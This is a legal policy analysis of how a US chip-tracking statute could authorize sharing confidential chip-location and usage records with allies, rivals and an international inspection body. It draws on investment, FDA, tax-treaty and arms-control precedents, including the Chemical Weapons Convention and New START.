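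Under both laws, an American official who leaks shared information faces more legal risk than a foreign one, and neither law sets a penalty for a foreign ministry that publishes what it receives. Under the committee's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, someone who improperly discloses a CFIUS filing faces the Defense Production Act's criminal penalties, which also protect BIS's industry surveys. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) describes the outbound law's own penalties as applying to investors who break the investment rules, so the Trade Secrets Act is the obvious sanction for a leak.

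### Could a rival count as a "partner"?

Section 4565 defines thirteen terms, but not "ally" or "partner". A lawyer for the administration could argue that Congress must have meant "partner" to add something to "ally", so the word presumably covers countries with which the United States has no defence pact. The lawyer could add that a government that has signed an AI agreement with the United States is its partner in that agreement, and that officials routinely speak of "treaty partners" without implying friendship.

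The rest of the wording makes this reading hard to accept. The exchange process in the CFIUS law is meant to protect the national security of the United States "and those countries", and to help them act together against risky investment. The outbound law is even harder to read this way, because it exists to keep American money out of particular countries, and it would be odd for it to treat China as a country of concern in one section and a partner in another. Latham & Watkins lists the countries of concern as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under the Maduro regime, although the expansion beyond China takes effect only when Treasury issues new regulations.

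An official should therefore assume that the formula excludes a rival. It probably also excludes the international inspection body, because that body is not a "governmental entity of" any one country and some of the governments backing it may be neither allies nor partners.

Copying the formula into a chip statute could make the rival's request harder to grant than having no such clause. Today the Commerce Secretary can approve disclosure to any recipient by determining that it is in the national interest. If Congress enacted a clause for allies and partners only, a company could argue that Congress had considered foreign recipients and deliberately left the others out. A court might disagree, since permitting one disclosure doesn't necessarily forbid another, but an official would have to explain why Congress wrote the limit. The drug law avoids this problem with a sentence preserving any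 other legal power to share confidential information, and a chip statute could do the same.

### Commerce's own rule on technology supply chains

BIS also runs a programme that can block purchases of information technology linked to foreign adversaries. Its confidentiality rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 791.102*, lets the Commerce Secretary disclose unpublished company material when a government body of an ally or partner requests it, but "only to the extent necessary for national security purposes". The Commerce Department, which would hold the chip records, therefore already works under this standard. The same part of the Code, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, also has a section identifying the foreign adversaries, which would be unlikely to qualify as partners.

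Unlike the investment laws, the rule allows this sharing only if the foreign government asks for the information. Suppose BIS noticed that 40 of the 512 chips had failed a check and suspected a broker in the ally's capital. Under wording like this, BIS would have to wait for a request from a government that might not know it had a reason to ask. Another exception allows disclosure to the public or affected third parties to prevent imminent harm. It is a poor substitute for an ordinary tip between enforcement agencies, because it applies only after the Secretary has found that a related transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

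The supply-chain rule also has weaker legal authority than the 2018 and 2025 investment provisions, which are acts of Congress. It rests on an executive order and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President respond to unusual foreign threats (Federal Register, 2024). It is unclear whether that power satisfies the test in *Chrysler v. Brown*. The rule cites the Trade Secrets Act's penalties, so an official who wrongly concluded that a disclosure was authorized would personally risk those penalties. That is a good reason to put the permission to share chip records in the statute and leave only the details to regulation.

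### What the Food and Drug Administration could share before 2012

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more useful experience than any of the investment programmes, because it has been arguing with companies about foreign disclosure for half a century. It started with a restrictive rule, adopted in 1974, that a record lawfully disclosed to any member of the public was open to everyone. As the agency later recounted in the Federal Register, it expressly declined to make an exception for foreign governments, so sharing a company's file with a foreign regulator would have meant making it public.

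The FDA's experience shows that an agency can treat a foreign ministry as part of the public and later regret it. But the FDA chose that rule itself, so it doesn't settle what "public disclosure" means in export law. The current version, 21 CFR 20.89, still gives foreign officials the same status as any member of the public by default, with a series of exceptions.

The most important exception, from November 1993, covered confidential commercial information about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the current rule, the foreign agency must show in writing that it has authority to protect the information, and must promise not to disclose it unless the company gives permission or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The FDA must also find either that the company has consented or that disclosure would serve public health. Sharing a record on these terms does not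 oblige the FDA to release it to everyone else.

The drug law separately bans disclosing trade secrets about manufacturing methods and processes, so the FDA could send those abroad only with the company's express written authorization.

There was one ingenious way round. A foreign scientist visiting the FDA for a joint review or long-term training could *read* manufacturing secrets on the agency's premises. The FDA had to keep physical control of the documents, and the visitor had to sign a promise of secrecy and declare that they had no financial interest in the industry. This would suit some chip data very well. The rival's experts could check utilization figures in a room in Washington and leave with a yes-or-no answer, without anyone sending the rival a file. (They could still remember a few numbers, of course.)

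Most of the hypothetical chip record resembles the material the FDA could already share by regulation, because an end user's name, a site and a utilization figure are commercial facts. The design of the chip's security mechanism is the closest match to a manufacturing secret.

### The Haitian inspection report and international bodies

The FDA's 1993 rule covered governments but not international organizations, which limited what the agency could share during an epidemic of kidney failure that killed nearly 90 children in Haiti. Investigators traced the deaths to a contaminated liquid medicine made in the country. The FDA inspected the manufacturer for the Haitian government, and its report contained some confidential commercial information. When the Pan American Health Organization, which was helping Haiti's health ministry, asked for the report, the FDA had to refuse. The agency explained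 in the Federal Register (2000) that it supplied the information only after other sources had made it public.

The inspection body in the invented case could also fall outside a permission written for "foreign governments", even if it had the best reason of any recipient to have the data.

The FDA's solution in 2000 was to count certain international organizations as foreign agencies. The organization must have been created by a law, treaty or other governmental action, which excludes private groups, and its work must concern common standards or public health. Both the organization and the individual who receives the information must commit in writing to keep it secret.

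Drug companies raised objections close to the ones chipmakers would raise. They argued that such bodies have no enforcement role and don't need commercial secrets, that some of the countries these bodies serve protect intellectual property poorly, and that nobody could enforce a promise of secrecy against them. The FDA replied that it obtained the company's consent in almost every case, and that a recipient could not pass the information to a government without the company's or the FDA's permission. The FDA could also stop cooperating with any body that broke its promise of secrecy.

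The FDA gave a more specific answer on enforcement. Many international organizations are immune from lawsuits in the United States because the President has designated them for immunity, and the President can revoke that designation if they abuse it. An employee who deliberately leaks a secret might also be acting outside their official functions and so lose personal immunity. The FDA cited a 1978 case in which a federal court let prosecutors charge United Nations employees with espionage. These remedies offer some protection, but they would do little about an inspector who had already returned to the rival country.

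Companies also wanted written notice of each disclosure. The FDA refused, because notice could warn a manufacturer that a foreign government was about to act against it. The same reasoning applies to the ally's request. If BIS had to tell Example Cloud that investigators were asking about its 512 chips, Example Cloud would have time to move the chips or buy empty server cases as decoys.

### How certification works

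In July 2012 Congress let the FDA share trade secrets with foreign governments without the company's consent. The power is in 21 U.S.C. 379(c), which sets out three steps.

First, the Health Secretary must **certify** that the foreign government has both the authority and the "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The Secretary may delegate this decision to the FDA Commissioner, but not to anyone lower.

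The foreign government must also promise, in a **written agreement**, to keep the information secret unless the company gives written permission or the Secretary declares a public health emergency relevant to the information.

Finally, the transfer must fit one of two circumstances. First, the FDA may send information about an inspection if the agreement limits the recipient to civil regulatory uses, and if either the FDA reasonably believes or the agreement establishes that the recipient could obtain the information under its own powers. Second, the FDA may send other trade secrets as part of an investigation, or to warn that one may be necessary, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

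The FDA did not certify the EU's medicines agency and the European Commission's health directorate under the law until 2017. Before then, it could not share full inspection reports with them, according to the Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union*. Those two bodies can still pass the information only to national regulators that have made their own arrangements with the FDA. The FDA has also certified regulators in Britain, Germany and Portugal, all friendly countries.

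The FDA certified the EU bodies although the statute refers only to a "foreign government" and neither body is a national government. It evidently read the term broadly enough to include them. That reading helps the inspection body by analogy, but nobody should rely on it when Congress could add the words "or international organization".

The promises are weaker than a reader of the statute might expect. In its matching commitment to the Europeans, the FDA promises to report promptly any attempt by a court or legislature to obtain their information, but under its terms the parties do not intend the commitment to create legal rights or obligations. This is probably enough between regulators who deal with each other every week. A rival government would have much less to lose by breaking such a promise, so an agreement with one should be binding.

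Getting foreign officials to sign the required paperwork can also be difficult. The FDA found in the 1990s that some foreign agencies did not know which official had authority to sign, or feared that a signature would create an international agreement needing their legislature's approval. It stopped requiring the paperwork for its own draft rules and guidance but kept the requirement for company information. A chip programme could likewise require signed paperwork for company records but not for national totals.

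### How the FDA uses the power

The Commissioner handles certification but does not have to approve every transfer, which would create a bottleneck. The FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) lets the leaders of 20 centres and offices approve a single disclosure or a series of them. These leaders cannot delegate this authority further. Under a similar arrangement for chips, the Commerce Secretary would approve the country once, and a senior BIS official would approve each record.

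The FDA does not publish a count of the trade secrets it sends abroad. The nearest available evidence is its count of foreign regulators' inspections that it relies on, which measures what it accepts rather than what it sends. Under an agreement in force since November 2017, American and European regulators can rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for the 2025 fiscal year counted 392 routine foreign inspections that the agency relied on, plus one that followed a specific concern. Of the routine inspections, 368 took place in the EU and 24 in Britain. None took place in China or India, where the FDA's own inspectors visited 435 drug and device establishments that year. Since October 2025, EU authorities have been able to rely on inspections the FDA conducts outside the United States, according to the European Medicines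 Agency.

Governments have to build this kind of trust one agency at a time. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, recognition of the EU's human-drug regulators took about two years, with exclusions for some of them. Malta's recognition, for example, does not cover sterile products. Recognition concerns whether a regulator can inspect, and is separate from the certificate that it can keep secrets. Judging by the numbers for China and India, the model seems to work best between governments that already trust each other, whereas an AI agreement with a rival would need to produce reliable data without that trust.

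The drug law's tests also need changes before anyone applies them to chips. One test requires the recipient to have the power to obtain the inspection information itself. A foreign drug regulator can often demand a manufacturer's documents as a condition of selling in its market. The ally in the invented case has no such power over a data centre in the host country, so it would fail the test, although its request is the least controversial of the three. The host country would usually pass, and the inspection body might too if the agreement gave it the right to enter the site.

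The limit to civil regulatory uses would also be a problem, since the ally may want to prosecute the broker. The alternative test, serious harm from a drug, has no obvious equivalent for chip records. A test of "reasonable grounds to believe that the chips have been diverted" would allow sharing with the ally, but not with a rival that only wants to check a declaration.

### Tax information, where an agreement decides

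American tax law protects taxpayers' information at least as strictly as export law protects licence files, but it lets the government send that information abroad regularly, including by automatic exchange. Section 6103(k)(4) of title 26 permits disclosure to the "competent authority" of a foreign government that has a tax convention or another agreement on exchanging tax information with the United States, but only within the agreement's terms. The IRS's *11.3.25 Disclosure to Foreign Countries Pursuant to Tax Treaties* (2023), part of its staff manual, explains how this works.

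Each country designates one competent authority, and everything passes through it. On the American side this is the head of the IRS division for large and international businesses. Information can then move in three ways:

1. **On request**, when the foreign authority asks about a particular taxpayer.
2. **Spontaneously**, when one side finds something the other would want to know.
3. **Automatically**, in regular batches, such as reports of tax withheld from people living abroad.

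All three kinds of sharing apply to chip data. Answering the ally's question about the 512 chips would be sharing on request, a BIS warning about a suspicious broker would be spontaneous, and the inspection body's monthly list would be automatic. A statute that authorized all three would avoid the supply-chain rule's limitation that an ally has to ask first.

The wording can also cover rivals such as China, whose 1984 income tax treaty with the United States provides for exchanges of information. Congress had only to accept that an agreement existed and that its terms allowed the exchange, not to decide whether China was a partner in any wider sense. Because the statute also recognizes bilateral agreements that are not treaties, the executive branch can add a country without asking Congress for a new secrecy exception.

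The power is useful for correcting errors as well as catching cheats. A summary of the IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 202346025* (2023) describes a case in which foreign account reports wrongly indicated that American customers had no taxpayer number. IRS lawyers concluded that section 6103(k)(4) could authorize sending the correct details to the foreign tax authority. BIS would often face similar errors with chips. If a mistyped serial number caused a declared batch not to match, the quickest remedy would be to send back the correct number.

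One serious limit is that tax treaties exempt information that would reveal business or trade secrets. A chip agreement with the same exemption could let a party withhold much of what the rival wants, including utilization figures and perhaps customer lists. The IRS also generally withholds complete tax returns and anything that might identify a confidential informant. A chip agreement could adopt the informant rule unchanged, but it would have to specify which commercial entries the parties must exchange even though they are sensitive.

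Tax law also has the strongest protections against misuse by the sender. The IRS must record each disclosure to a foreign government. Under the general tax-secrecy provisions, unlawful disclosure can bring criminal penalties (sections 7213 and 7213A) and a claim for civil damages (section 7431). Export-control law, by contrast, leaves a company almost no way to challenge a release. If Congress wanted chipmakers to tolerate routine sharing, a right to compensation for unlawful disclosure would be a fairly small concession, because lawful transfers could continue as before.

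A log of disclosures would also help BIS to notice when monthly updates were adding up to a list sensitive enough to classify.

### Protecting what the other government sends

The drug and tax laws also protect incoming information, and they do it differently.

Under section 379(b), the FDA can withhold certain drug information that a foreign government supplied voluntarily and on condition of secrecy. This requires a written agreement that states how long the protection lasts. If the agreement gives no end date, the limit is 36 months. Other legal protections continue after this one expires. The FDA cannot use the section to withhold information from Congress or disobey a court order.

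Three years may be long enough for a drug inspection but too short for a declaration of where a rival keeps its chips, since a data centre can stay in the same place for decades while its chips change.

The tax rule, in the U.S. Code's *§ 6105. Confidentiality of information arising under treaty obligations*, is stricter. It forbids disclosing tax treaty information unless an exception applies, such as the one for people entitled to the information under the treaty. According to the IRS, other federal agencies generally can't get this information for non-tax purposes, even where the ordinary tax-secrecy rules would allow it. The IRS stamps the documents so that staff know which rules apply.

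A rival would want something similar for its chip declarations, because it would not want its list of data centres to reach the Pentagon's targeting staff. American officials would be uncomfortable with this, because an agreement on AI is partly about national security and they would want defence and intelligence analysts to check the declaration for lies. A chip statute could let those analysts use the declaration for verification and forbid other uses, but neither country would have a way to confirm that the other was obeying such a limit.

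The tax law sets looser limits on disclosing totals. Treasury may disclose treaty information that does not relate to a particular taxpayer if, after consulting the other government, it finds that disclosure would not impair tax administration. A similar rule for chips could allow the government to publish a national total, unless doing so would reveal another country's confidential total.

### Devices a chip statute could borrow

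The ally-or-partner wording is enough to allow sharing with the ally, and Congress would probably accept it with little argument. Answering the rival's request would require the tax law's approach, in which an agreement determines who receives what. The same approach would work for the inspection body, but only if the new statute mentions international organizations, because section 6103(k)(4) covers only foreign governments.

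A certification requirement could be added to either. It would reassure companies, but the Commerce Secretary might be unable to certify the rival's request. The Secretary may believe that the rival will keep a file from the public but use all of it to help its own chip industry. The Secretary could at least assess a certificate limited to what the agreement requires, such as secrecy from outsiders and no use by state-owned competitors.

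The table tests the main devices on the invented requests. It assumes that Congress has adapted each one to chip records.

| Device | Model | Ally's investigation | Rival's check of a declaration | Inspection body's monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to an "ally or partner" | Investment laws and supply-chain rule | Works | Almost certainly excluded | Probably excluded |
| Recipient chosen by agreement | Tax law | Works once an agreement exists | Works, unless the agreement exempts trade secrets | Works if the statute covers international bodies |
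| Certificate that the recipient can keep secrets | Drug law | Should pass, perhaps slowly | Hard to certify honestly | Possible if the body has its own security rules |
| Recipient could obtain the data itself | Drug law | Fails, because the site is in another country | Fails | Passes for sites it may inspect |
| Reading under supervision | FDA's visiting-scientist rule | Seldom necessary | Useful for utilization figures | Useful for sensitive files, too slow for monthly lists |
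| Company consent | Investment, drug and tax laws | Asking could warn the suspect | Useful if BIS obtains it with the licence | Useful for utilization figures |
| Log of every disclosure | Tax law | Useful if the file leaks | Shows how much the rival has accumulated | Shows when updates add up to a sensitive list |
| Secrecy for incoming data | Drug and tax laws | Encourages tips | Probably a condition of any exchange | Protects its inspection reports |

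## Compare the US laws that carry out arms control inspections

Congress has passed two laws to carry out treaties under which American companies' data go to international bodies whose members include Russia and China. The law for the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to send the data, makes it a crime for officials to leak them, and makes the United States liable if an inspector steals a trade secret. The law for nuclear inspections has only one sentence on confidentiality, but it bars inspectors from sites that matter to national security.

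These laws are the closest American models for the hypothetical inspection body's request. However, Congress wrote both around existing treaty texts, and both mainly cover factories in the United States. A chip mandate would probably come before any treaty, and would cover chips in other countries.

### The chemical weapons statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare plants that make or use certain dangerous chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks the declarations. Its permanent staff is called the Technical Secretariat. More than 190 countries belong to the convention, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*.

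The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. Commerce issued its regulations in 1999, and BIS reports that the first declarations from American industry went to the OPCW in March 2000, almost three years after the country joined the Convention. A government that promises data before it has a law for collecting and sharing them can expect a similar delay.

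Section 404 of the Act (22 U.S.C. 6744), in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, has different rules for different recipients:

- **The public** cannot use FOIA to get confidential business information that the government acquired under the Act or the Convention.
- **The Technical Secretariat and other member countries** must receive information "in accordance with the Convention", and in particular with its annex on confidentiality.
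- **Congressional committees** with jurisdiction can obtain it by written request, and federal agencies can obtain it to enforce any law.
- **Anyone else** may receive it only if the government determines that disclosure is in the national interest.

The rule on the Technical Secretariat settles most of the questions that make ECRA difficult. Officials do not have to argue about whether a foreign ministry is part of "the public", and the statute plainly supplies the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. The rule also covers rivals without naming them, because it refers to every member of the Convention. But the word "shall" limits officials' discretion. If relations with Russia deteriorate, they can withhold a declaration only if the Convention allows it.

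Disclosures in the national interest have a separate procedure. The State Department decides whether to release the information after consulting other agencies. It must normally notify the company and wait 30 days before the release. If the company objects, it gets a hearing, and the department must tell it the outcome at least 10 days before the planned release. The government can skip the notice if giving it would harm national security or law enforcement.

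None of this applies to routine transfers to the OPCW, which companies already expect when they file. A chip statute could divide disclosures in the same way. Example Cloud would get no separate notice of the inspection body's monthly list, because it would already know about the list from the statute. It would get notice if BIS wanted to send the same record to someone the statute did not mention. The law enforcement exception would let BIS answer the ally without alerting a suspected smuggler.

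### Penalties, and two drafting problems

Under section 404, a current or former federal employee who knowingly and wilfully discloses protected information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The offence expressly covers disclosure to anyone outside the United States. It also applies to employees of the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, though they may have immunity from prosecution unless the OPCW waives it.

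A new statute modeled on this section should fix two problems. First, the offence covers information whose disclosure subsection (a) prohibits, but subsection (a) prohibits disclosure only under FOIA. An employee who sold a file to a competitor could argue that subsection (a) did not forbid the sale. A court would probably reject this argument, since the offence covers disclosure "in any manner to any person", but the new statute could avoid the problem by banning unauthorized disclosure.

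The second problem is that section 404 cites FOIA's section 552(a), whereas a statute passed today must cite Exemption 3 itself, section 552(b)(3).

### How Commerce marks and sends the data

BIS runs the industrial side of the Convention, so the agency that would hold chip records already sends company data to an international body. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* (15 CFR part 718) treats any commercial sale, shipment or use of a covered chemical as confidential, along with anything that identifies the type or quantity a plant uses.

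BIS has decided in advance which boxes on its forms contain confidential information. It treats every box as confidential on the main forms for the most dangerous chemicals, and none on the form for ordinary organic chemicals. A company has to mark only the extra material it attaches, and explain how disclosure would hurt it competitively. This approach would work well for chips. BIS could list "end user" and "monthly utilization" as confidential once, so that thousands of companies wouldn't have to mark the same entries every month.

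The OPCW has three secrecy markings, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", and the United States marks all the facility information in its declarations as "protected". Other members can still ask the OPCW for certain confidential information from declarations, but must then store it at the same level of secrecy. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret while they work for the OPCW and for five years afterwards. Five years would probably be enough for a chip's location, but not for the design of a security mechanism that stays in use longer.

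Companies must give notice before exporting a Schedule 1 chemical, the category closest to weapons, and the United States passes information from these notices to the Technical Secretariat. Under BIS's rules, the notices fall outside the Act's provisions on business information, and their confidentiality depends instead on the export-control regulations and FOIA's exemptions. The government therefore already sends information that it protects from the public under export-control rules to an international body whose members include rivals.

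This supports the narrow reading of "public disclosure" in ECRA. It may also explain why ECRA's confidentiality clause lists information "furnished" in connection with a treaty. The support is only modest because BIS last amended the rule in 2008, ten years before ECRA, and the rule does not identify the authority for sending the notices. The 1998 Act may provide that authority, since it lets the President carry out the Convention, but no such law exists for chips.

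### What inspectors see in a factory

When the OPCW wants to inspect an American plant, the State Department notifies the company and BIS asks for its consent. If the company refuses, the government can seek a warrant. BIS staff escort the inspectors, who check the company's declaration against the plant and its records.

For some chemicals, inspectors check that the inventory balances. For production, the opening inventory plus the amount produced should equal transfers plus the closing inventory, according to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*. The same method could be used at a data centre. If Example Cloud started the month with 512 chips, received none and sent 12 away for repair, inspectors should find 500. The method suits chips better than chemicals because chips do not evaporate or stick to the sides of a tank, and each has a serial number.

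Records that inspectors read stay at the plant unless the company agrees otherwise. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* also advises companies to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and plan routes that avoid sensitive areas. BIS treats information as confidential only if the company tells it that the information is confidential.

American industry had worried that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would expose trade secrets. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, warned of an unavoidable trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that preparation could reduce the risk. The opening statement at a Senate hearing in April 1997 warned that foreign competitors could use the treaty for industrial espionage, according to the transcript in FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

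Early inspections went better than critics had feared. Brock (2000), *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, is testimony from Congress's auditors about the first seven companies that the OPCW inspected. The companies believed they had generally protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. One had moved barrels of unrelated chemicals out of sight, and another had covered the labels on its pipes. Some gave inspectors summary sheets because the raw production figures would have revealed too much. The companies' estimates of their costs ranged from $6,000 to $107,000.

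Seven companies is a small sample, and a company may not know that an inspector has memorized something. But the practical methods would be easy to apply in a data centre, where most of the sensitive material is on screens and labels.

The United States also uses its right under the Convention to reject individual inspectors. Brock reported that by 2000 it had blocked Cuban and Iranian nationals from inspecting American plants. The hypothetical inspection body employs some of the rival's citizens, so an agreement could let a host country reject particular people without rejecting the inspection. But if the United States rejected every inspector from the rival, the rival would probably reject every American inspector.

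### Who pays if an inspector steals a secret

Section 103 of the Act (22 U.S.C. 6713) makes the US government answer for the conduct of international inspectors whom it does not employ. Ordinary takings law would leave a company struggling to show that a foreign inspector's theft was the government's act. The U.S. Code removes that difficulty and several others:

1. The company notifies the State Department at least a year before suing. During that year the department must seek redress through diplomacy and other means.
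2. The company then presents initial evidence to the Court of Federal Claims that an inspector or other OPCW official took or revealed its proprietary information without authorization.
3. If the court accepts that evidence, the government has to disprove the claim. It cannot plead sovereign immunity, the usual rule that nobody may sue the government without its consent.
4. If the United States has to pay, its policy is to recover the money from those responsible.

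The third step favors the company, because it is very hard to prove that someone did not pass on a secret. The court also considers whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. For example, it could help the company if a competitor announced a suspiciously similar process the following year.

The Act backs the fourth step with sanctions. They last at least ten years for an inspector whose conduct made the United States liable, and for foreign companies that knowingly helped the inspector reveal the secret. A government that knowingly helped faces at least five years without American arms sales, aid or bank loans, although the President can waive this for national security. The United States may also refuse visas to the inspector and the inspector's spouse and minor children. Several of these penalties would have little effect on a rival that already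 buys no American arms and receives no American aid.

No company appears to have brought a claim for compensation under section 103. The Act requires the President to report to Congress each year on anyone claiming to have lost trade secrets, but part of that report is classified, so a claim that never reached court might not be public. The lack of cases is mildly reassuring, but there have also been few inspections. BIS had hosted 67 by February 2006, and the Department of Commerce had marked the hundredth by about the start of 2009.

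Section 103 covers takings by OPCW officials and US officials, but does not mention officials of other member countries. Suppose the OPCW lawfully gave an American company's declaration to another government, and someone in that government's trade ministry passed it to a local manufacturer. The company could not rely on the shifted burden of proof, which applies only to the acts of OPCW officials and inspectors. A chip law with the same wording would therefore protect companies fairly well against the inspection body's staff, but poorly against a rival government that received the records directly.

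### The nuclear Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly making weapons. An Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The United States, which openly has nuclear weapons, did not have to accept one. It volunteered in order to encourage others, according to the findings in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*.

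The order of events differed from that for chemical weapons because the United States had the statute and regulations ready before it owed the IAEA any data. It signed the Protocol in June 1998, Congress passed the implementing statute in December 2006, and the Protocol took effect for the United States in January 2009.

American companies report to BIS on civil nuclear work that does not use nuclear material, such as research or making parts for centrifuges. The government combines their reports into a national declaration. The Protocol also calls for quarterly reports on exports of certain nuclear equipment. Each report lists the type of equipment, the quantity, the date, and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it.

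This report is the closest existing equivalent to sending a chip record to an international body. It shows that the United States has agreed to tell a body whose members include its rivals where sensitive American exports are supposed to end up. However, the report describes the buyer's plan at the time of export and, unlike a location check on a chip, does not track the equipment afterwards.

The statute covers confidentiality in one sentence, section 8131, which exempts everything the government acquires under the Protocol from FOIA. As codified, it has no counterpart to section 404's notice procedure or section 103's liability. It also doesn't expressly direct officials to send company data to the IAEA. It authorizes the President to "implement and carry out" the Protocol, which should be enough because the Protocol specifies the data. The same general words in a chip law would provide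 much weaker authority if no agreement yet specified which data to share.

The statute is stricter with companies. Refusing access or failing to report can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and up to five years in prison. Inspectors normally need the owner's consent or a warrant. They cannot examine prices, personnel files, research data or most financial data unless the Protocol requires it.

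### The national security exclusion

Article 1.b of its Protocol lets the United States exclude any site, activity or information of "direct national security significance". The statute makes this exclusion mandatory for Defense and Energy Department sites by barring the government from declaring any such site, past or present, or opening it to inspection under the Protocol. Nothing in the statute permits giving the IAEA classified information.

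The executive branch must send Congress a list of the sites it intends to declare to the IAEA at least 60 days before declaring them. It must give the same notice before adding or removing a site. It must also certify that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined it. At least every five years, the President must reassess whether inspections could expose secrets.

A milder tool, "managed access", protects sensitive things at sites that inspectors visit. BIS's team can remove papers or cover equipment, and its leader decides whether a request fits the Protocol. If these measures keep inspectors from finding out what they need, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the team to make every reasonable effort to offer another way. In a data centre, BIS might withhold a customer's name but let inspectors count the racks.

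Managed access would suit an AI agreement well, but the national security exclusion would be much more troublesome. Keeping inspectors out of American weapons laboratories does little harm to the nuclear system, because everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would depend on covering the largest data centres, which are the sites either government could most easily call significant to national security. If each side could exclude whatever it liked, its rival might receive a list containing only unimportant sites. A narrower exclusion could cover only military sites and require each side to declare how many chips it had left out.

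The classification rule would also cause a problem. If BIS classified the full list of exported chips, a statute that copied the nuclear statute's wording would not authorize BIS to send that list to the inspection body. The 60-day notice would not work for monthly updates either, since chips could move twice before the first notice period ended. Congress could require notice only for new kinds of site and exempt routine changes.

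### Data exchange under New START

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011. Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers with their locations, and it reported changes in between. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could check on site. Under Article VII, both governments could publish the overall totals but had to keep the identifiers, site diagrams and coordinates secret unless they agreed otherwise.

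This is very close to what the rival wants for chips, and it shows that two hostile governments can exchange frequent, detailed data on individual items. But because the data concerned the governments' own weapons, no company risked exposing its customer list, and Congress did not need a provision like section 404. The treaty therefore offers little guidance on protecting business secrets.

New START also shows how quickly a data exchange can stop. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying the data, and the United States then withheld much of its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

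### What carries over to chips

A chip statute could copy three provisions of the chemical statute almost unchanged: the duty to send data to named recipients, the separate notice procedure for everyone else, and the tougher penalty for leaks. The table shows why the rest would need more changes.

| | Chemical weapons | Additional Protocol | New START | Chip mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | Treaty in force 1997, statute 1998 | Signed 1998, statute 2006, in force 2009 | Treaty; no statute on company secrets | Probably the statute |
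| Whose data? | Chemical companies | Civil nuclear companies | The two governments | Chip sellers and data-centre operators |
| Where are the items? | In the declaring country | In the declaring country, plus exports | Mainly at each side's own bases | Mostly in third countries |
| How often? | Mainly yearly | Yearly; exports quarterly | Twice yearly, plus notifications | Possibly every day |
| Who receives the data? | OPCW and member countries | IAEA | The other party | Undecided |

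Monitoring chips would produce far more records than chemical weapons declarations do. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention make annual declarations (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Between March 2000 and February 2006, BIS sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments for all of American industry. If a landmark server checked each of the 512 hypothetical chips once a day, this single batch would produce 186,880 log entries a year (512 × 365). Nobody could review those one at a time for trade secrets, so officials would have to approve whole categories of data in advance and send the inspection body results and exceptions instead of raw logs.

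Frequent reports of chip usage can reveal large training runs, so a chip agreement could require usage data to be delayed or given as a monthly average, even if it required prompt reports of chips that had moved.

Data centres in third countries are a harder problem. Under the chemical and nuclear systems, each government declares the plants on its own territory, and it can require their owners to cooperate and send its own staff to escort the inspectors. BIS would be reporting on a data centre in another country. It already checks exports abroad, and its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. But it needs the host government's cooperation for these checks, and it cannot get an American warrant to enter a building in Malaysia, for example.

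If the host country also joined the agreement, both governments might declare the same chips. Suppose the United States reported 512 and the host reported 500 because 12 were away for repair. The inspection body could mistakenly count 1,012 chips, or suspect that someone had stolen 12. The agreement would have to specify who declares exported chips, who only confirms the number, and who compensates Example Cloud if an inspector steals its secrets. Congress accepted that liability for inspections of American plants, with federal escorts present. It is much less likely to accept it for a foreign company's building where the host government is in charge.

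Rivals may also worry about what else the United States does with trade data. BIS's *FY 2023 Annual Report* says that in 2023 the agency supplied chemical trade information to support an effort to remove Russia from the OPCW's Executive Council, and Russia lost its seat. The report does not specify whether any of that information came from treaty declarations. A rival deciding whether to declare its chips would want a rule on such uses of declarations.

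The lack of a chip treaty is the biggest obstacle to copying section 404. The key sentence of section 404 is short because it refers to the Convention, which already specified what members must declare and how the recipients must protect it. A chip mandate passed before any agreement would have no such text to refer to. The nuclear statute shows that Congress can legislate before an agreement takes effect, but in 2006 it already had a signed Protocol that listed the equipment to report.

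## Write the sharing clause into the first mandate

Congress could settle most of the legal doubts about sharing chip records in a page or two. The best version would probably let BIS share with listed friendly governments as soon as the chip mandate starts. It would also let BIS share with rival governments and with an inspection body, but only once an AI agreement is in force. Companies would then know from the start who might see their data.

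**The clause below, (A) to (J), is an original illustration and does not come from any bill.** It could go at the end of subsection (b) of the June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House, or into the enacted text if Congress passes a mandate.

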